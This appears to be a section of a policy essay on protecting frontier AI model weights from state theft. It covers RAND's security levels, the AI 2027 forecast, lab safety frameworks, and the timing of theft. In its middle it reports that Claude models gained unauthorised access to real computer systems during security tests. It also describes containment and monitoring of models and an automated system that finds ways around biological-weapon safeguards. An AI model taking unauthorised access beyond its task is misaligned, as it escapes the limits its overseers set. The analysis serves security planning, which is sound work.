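A thief that copies a well-aligned model might get a safer model than it would have trained itself. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models seemed pretty well aligned, though he remained very worried about future ones. Some of the knowledge needed to keep a model aligned is also public. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is free for anyone to use for any purpose, and Kutasov and colleagues describe in detail how they trained models on it.

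Governments also have strong reason to want AI they can control, because a model that deceived its operators could threaten the state that stole it. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at Chinese institutions, agreed that developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does most of the work. They also wanted developers to be able to detect AI agents that misuse computing power. A government that shared these aims would still need the skill and time to achieve them, and even a model that obeyed the government that stole it could endanger everyone else.

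The developer may be careless too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models could reach the internet because an outside company had set up the test environment incorrectly. Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anyone who stole the weights would get a model with the same willingness. The developer knew about the incidents and could change its practices, but a thief would have to learn from the published account or from an accident of its own.

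### Pressure on the developer's safety work

A theft can also make the original model's successors less safe, because it shortens the developer's lead. *Situational Awareness* argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. For example, a developer could complete a three-month safety review and still be ahead with the longer lead, but not with the shorter one.

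The pressure is worse if Lermen is right that AI speeds up capability research more than safety research. Suppose a research model makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research twice as fast. In six months, the developer would make five years of ordinary progress in capabilities and one year in safety. To keep capabilities from outpacing safety, the developer would have to limit capability research to twice the ordinary speed, a fifth of what it could reach. It might accept that limit if it had no close rival, but after a theft it would fall behind any thief whose capability research went faster.

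The developer would be most tempted to cut the safety work that delays new models, such as long tests, outside reviews and human approval of the AI's decisions. Cutting this work would save time immediately, but the harm might not appear until a later generation of models. Clymer and colleagues warn that developers may already struggle to test and introduce new protections quickly enough when capabilities improve fast.

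The developer might discover a dangerous flaw in the model after the theft. Warning the thief could prevent an accident that harmed both countries, but it would help a rival use the model and might reveal how much the developer knew about the theft. If the developer kept quiet, the thief could keep using the flawed model to train its successor.

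## Securing models before they can automate research

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible that its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". The company's main deadline for better security is July 2027, and meeting it would not guarantee protection against the most capable states. Such protection might take a year with a government's full help and longer without it. If forecasts of rapid progress are right, developers will probably have models that can automate research before they can stop the best-equipped thieves from copying them.

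### RAND's five levels

RAND's scale defines each security level by the attackers a developer could keep out. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, summarises the levels as follows.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
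| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months, about 10 people |
| SL4 | Intelligence agencies and state-backed groups in routine operations | Up to $10 million | A year, about 100 people |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Several years, about 1,000 people |

An attack at the top level could cost more than training the model, so a state would attempt one only to steal something it could not soon build itself. Few states could afford such an attack. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so a billion-dollar attack would cost more than its annual cyber budget.

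Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives some idea of what the levels involve. At level 3, a developer might make sure no employee can reach the weights alone and make it harder to move data out. At level 4, it would also isolate the weights and guard its data centres more closely.

Level 5 is much harder to reach. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 kinds of attack, including software flaws, bribery and break-ins. A developer has to prepare for all of them, because strong protection against one kind does not stop the others. States can also reuse their tools, so another attack costs them much less than the first.

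Leading states probably have methods that outside experts have never seen. Their intrusions often go undiscovered for years, and national security experts told RAND that most of the best-funded attacks never become public. A developer therefore cannot test its defences against everything it might face. RAND judged in 2024 that stopping these states' top-priority operations was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

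RAND assumed that developers had to keep their models online for customers, which limits how far they can isolate them. A research model used only by the developer's staff would be easier to isolate, but it would still need connections to the developer's code and data and to the computers that run its experiments.

### The *AI 2027* security forecast

Dean rates the security of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately. A developer reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal its best model within two months. This standard covers a single attempt, and a popular target would face many. If ten independent attempts each had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40 percent.

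For secrets, Dean imagines the most useful 10 kilobytes of research findings from the past month. The developer has to keep a thief from getting more than one kilobyte of them, which is less than 200 words and short enough for an employee to memorise. Dean estimates that stealing secrets requires about a millionth as much data as stealing weights, but the forecast's figures, one kilobyte against two terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion.

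Dean thought that at the end of 2024, start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic could protect their weights only at level 2, partly because about 1,000 employees probably worked with the weights every day. Google might have been at level 3. In the forecast, the leading American developer reaches level 3 in 2026, level 4 after China steals its best model in early 2027, and level 5 late that year. China reaches level 5 a few months earlier because it has concentrated its research in one place and fears American cyberattacks.

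The American developer does not secure its secrets at level 5 until 2028. In 2026 about 2,000 employees have broad access to them, and Dean assumes that as many as 1 percent of these employees, or about 20 people, work for the other side, willingly or under pressure. The developer later cuts access to about 200 employees and then 100, which it can do because AI has taken over much of the research. Even then, it needs superhuman AI to watch the employees who still have access.

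How well model weights can be protected depends heavily on their file size. After the theft, the scenario's developer closes many of its data centres' fast connections, so copying its next model, which is about ten terabytes, would take more than three months. American intelligence agencies expect to notice an operation that long.

Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on the scenario before its release, found the date for level 5 vaguely plausible but doubted that these limits would work so well. Models might be smaller than the scenario assumes, with more of their ability coming from reinforcement learning, and a thief might distil what that training added into a different model instead of copying the whole file. If ten terabytes took three months to copy, one terabyte would take nine days. Greenblatt guessed that China would also have stolen at least one of the developer's later models, though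 a single theft remained possible. Research in 2026 on compressing model weights has made limits based on file size look even weaker.

### Whether security could be ready in time

Dean estimates that a developer would need about 12 months to raise the security of its weights from level 3 to level 5, even with very capable AI and a government that made it a top priority. Professionals Dean polled at AI security workshops largely agreed that companies would need government help to reach level 5, and many expected it to take more than six months of top-priority effort. People who attend such workshops may worry more about theft than other security experts, but they also know the problem better than most.

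The table shows how long a research model would exist before level 5 protection was ready if a developer already at level 3 started working towards level 5 in January 2027.

| Research model arrives | If the programme takes one year | If it takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 10 months | 34 months |
| December 2027 | 1 month | 25 months |
| July 2028 | Ready 6 months early | 18 months |

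Anthropic's roadmap allows for the earliest date, and the AI 2027 team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Models still do poorly at choosing research directions, so the later dates may be more realistic. But a delay of a year and a half would be enough only if the programme took about a year. A developer that started below level 3 would need longer.

### What the developers' rules require

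Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules that link security to how much AI research their models can do. The table compares Google's April 2026 rules with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company last revised in July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Company | Trigger | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Google | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress | Level 3 |
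| Google | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4, which Google wants the whole industry to adopt |
| Anthropic | Models can replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and looks likely to accelerate further | Research on stronger security and close monitoring of its own work, with about level 4 as a recommendation for the industry |
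| OpenAI | "High": a model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | OpenAI's own "High" security controls |
| OpenAI | "Critical": a superhuman AI researcher, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |

Google recommends less security for models that could help people make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate others than for models that can automate AI research. It recommends level 2, with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. For cyberattacks, it reasons that automated defences and society could adapt after a theft, so stronger security is probably not worthwhile. Google is more worried about the theft of a research model because the thief could use it to develop all the other dangerous abilities.

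Google still recommends only security level 3 for a model that speeds up research without automating it. It expects most of the speed-up to come from combining several models with the company's way of working, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. Evidence on today's models supports this, since most of the speed-up at Anthropic seems to come from AI working with skilled researchers.

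However, the rule for level 3 applies only after AI has sped up progress substantially, and a thief could copy the model while Google was still measuring its effect. Google tries to avoid this with alert thresholds, which should warn it before a model reaches one of these levels. In October it reported no significant speed-up, which suggests that it did not think AI had met this condition for level 3. Google also allows itself weaker security if it matches what other companies give similar models.

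According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

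Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Before continuing, it would need a strong argument that it had contained the danger. A theft could release Anthropic from this promise, because a competitor would then have the model too.

Anthropic has also changed its view of insiders. The security standard it introduced in May 2025 did not cover the threat from sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic wrote at the time that the dangers of automated AI research generally did not depend on weight theft. It now recommends that developers of models that can automate research protect those models against theft by top-tier states and misuse by their own staff, including the chief executive.

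Anthropic may already be close to its own research threshold. METR and the company both put Anthropic's recent speed-up at about twofold, so a small difference in measurement could decide whether the threshold applies. In February, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold. In July it specified that AI has to make progress accelerate, so steady progress does not count even if it would be far slower without AI.

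OpenAI's "High" level deals best with the problem of lead time. OpenAI describes it as an early milestone by which the company must have made significant progress on security for the "Critical" level. OpenAI's heavy use of AI agents suggests that its models may be near or past the "High" level.

OpenAI's "Critical" rule has been tested once, in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in that field. The framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate protections. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and began rewriting the framework. By September it was describing the safeguards it would use for Astra's release. A halt under such a rule may be short,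 because the developer decides which protections are enough.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document their safety arguments before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. Developers would then have to think about theft before the model was finished, which could help them secure it in time.

Google and Anthropic both recommend about level 4 for models that fully automate research, but level 4 protects only against routine state operations. A state that believed such a model could decide a technological race would probably make stealing it a top priority, and stopping that would require level 5. Anthropic partly allows for this, because it wants developers to plan for the strongest plausible attacker outside any credible safety agreement.

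### When a thief would strike

A thief that expects to succeed only once has to choose between stealing a weaker model now and a better but more strongly defended one later. In the earlier example, the thief's best alternative is six months old, and the developer's multiplier rises from 1.3 to 2 this year and from 2 to 5 next year. Stealing the newest model at the end of this year would gain the thief about one month of progress, and waiting another year would raise this to 4.5 months.

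By that measure, the thief should wait unless it expects its chance of success to fall by more than about three quarters. If the chance is 80 percent now, waiting is still the better choice as long as the chance next year is at least 19 percent.

The case for waiting is weaker when the gain is measured in calendar time, because research will be faster by then. At a multiplier of five, 4.5 months of progress takes about four weeks, while at a multiplier of two, one month of progress takes about two weeks. Waiting therefore gains the thief less than twice as much time as stealing now, and is worthwhile only if the thief's chance of success next year is at least 47 percent.

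The quality of the model could matter more than either calculation suggests. A thief with few researchers has a strong reason to wait for a model that needs no supervision. An experienced laboratory can already use today's models, and stealing one early gives it time to build tools and train staff before a better model is available.

A thief could break into a developer's systems early, stay hidden and copy the weights when they become more valuable. A developer that strengthens its defences in 2027 therefore also has to find any intruders who got in during 2026.

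### What security costs, and what delay costs

The strongest argument against tight security is that it slows research. Dean expected American companies to gain more in 2025 from letting many employees use the weights than from restricting access. Openly available models were nearly as capable, so there was less to protect. Google adds that strong security would do society little good unless the whole industry adopted it, because a thief could steal a similar model from a less careful company.

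Security also takes computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 percent more, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By the square-root rule from the race example, a developer that took this computing power from its research would slow down by about a tenth.

Waiting can still be the worse choice. In that example, a 10 percent slowdown lost the developer 3.6 months of progress in the year after the theft. If the developer also had to accept the slowdown in the year before, when it moves at twice the ordinary pace, it would lose six months in total. A thief as fast as the developer would shorten its lead by 21 months, so security that was certain to work would be worth the six months if the chance of theft was at least 29 percent. The slow thief would shorten the lead by only 4.8 months, less than the six months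 lost to security.

Preparing for strong security can slow research less than operating under it does. If preparation slowed research by only 2 percent in the first year, the total delay would be about 4.1 months, and a 19 percent chance of theft by the fast thief would justify it. Developers therefore have good reason to start early on slow work such as building isolated data centres, and to leave the most disruptive restrictions until a research model is close. This calculation includes only the effect on the developer's lead. The danger that a thief would train an unsafe successor would justify accepting a longer delay.

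### Security at the leading laboratories in late 2026

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do not give their current level on RAND's scale in these documents, and Anthropic's public roadmap omits details that could help attackers. Anthropic hopes to remain highly protected against "most attackers" who try to steal its weights, a weaker aim than stopping the best-funded states.

Anthropic published some of its planned controls in 2024. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and only with other people's approval. The company would also plant fake weights to detect intruders. Many of the planned measures were already in place at the time.

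Anthropic has found isolation harder. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It also postponed a study of such networks from May to September to work on more basic security, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had given less attention to the physical security that isolation would require.

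OpenAI already trains models without internet access, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported in November. If its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. The company can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents such isolation mainly as a way to contain the models. Isolation should also make the weights harder to copy from outside, but it does less to stop an employee who has permission to access them.

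AI can speed up some of this work. By January 2027, Anthropic plans to have AI searching records of its important development work for signs of theft or sabotage. It has also built an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. In 24 comparisons with human contest entries, the system beat the best entry 23 times and matched it once. It took one or two days, while the contests had taken weeks or months. These results suggest that AI could find other security flaws much faster than people do, although the tests covered misuse rather than weight theft.

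Finding flaws faster would not remove every delay, because developers would still have to build secure data centres, replace equipment, investigate staff and change how researchers work. The AI best able to help with the rest may be the research model, which would be available only once the developer already needed to protect it.

Attackers will have AI too. According to OpenAI, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer that gets such a model first can use it to look for flaws in its own systems and fix them before others get a similar one. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as Epoch AI estimated in October, the developer has about that long to do this.
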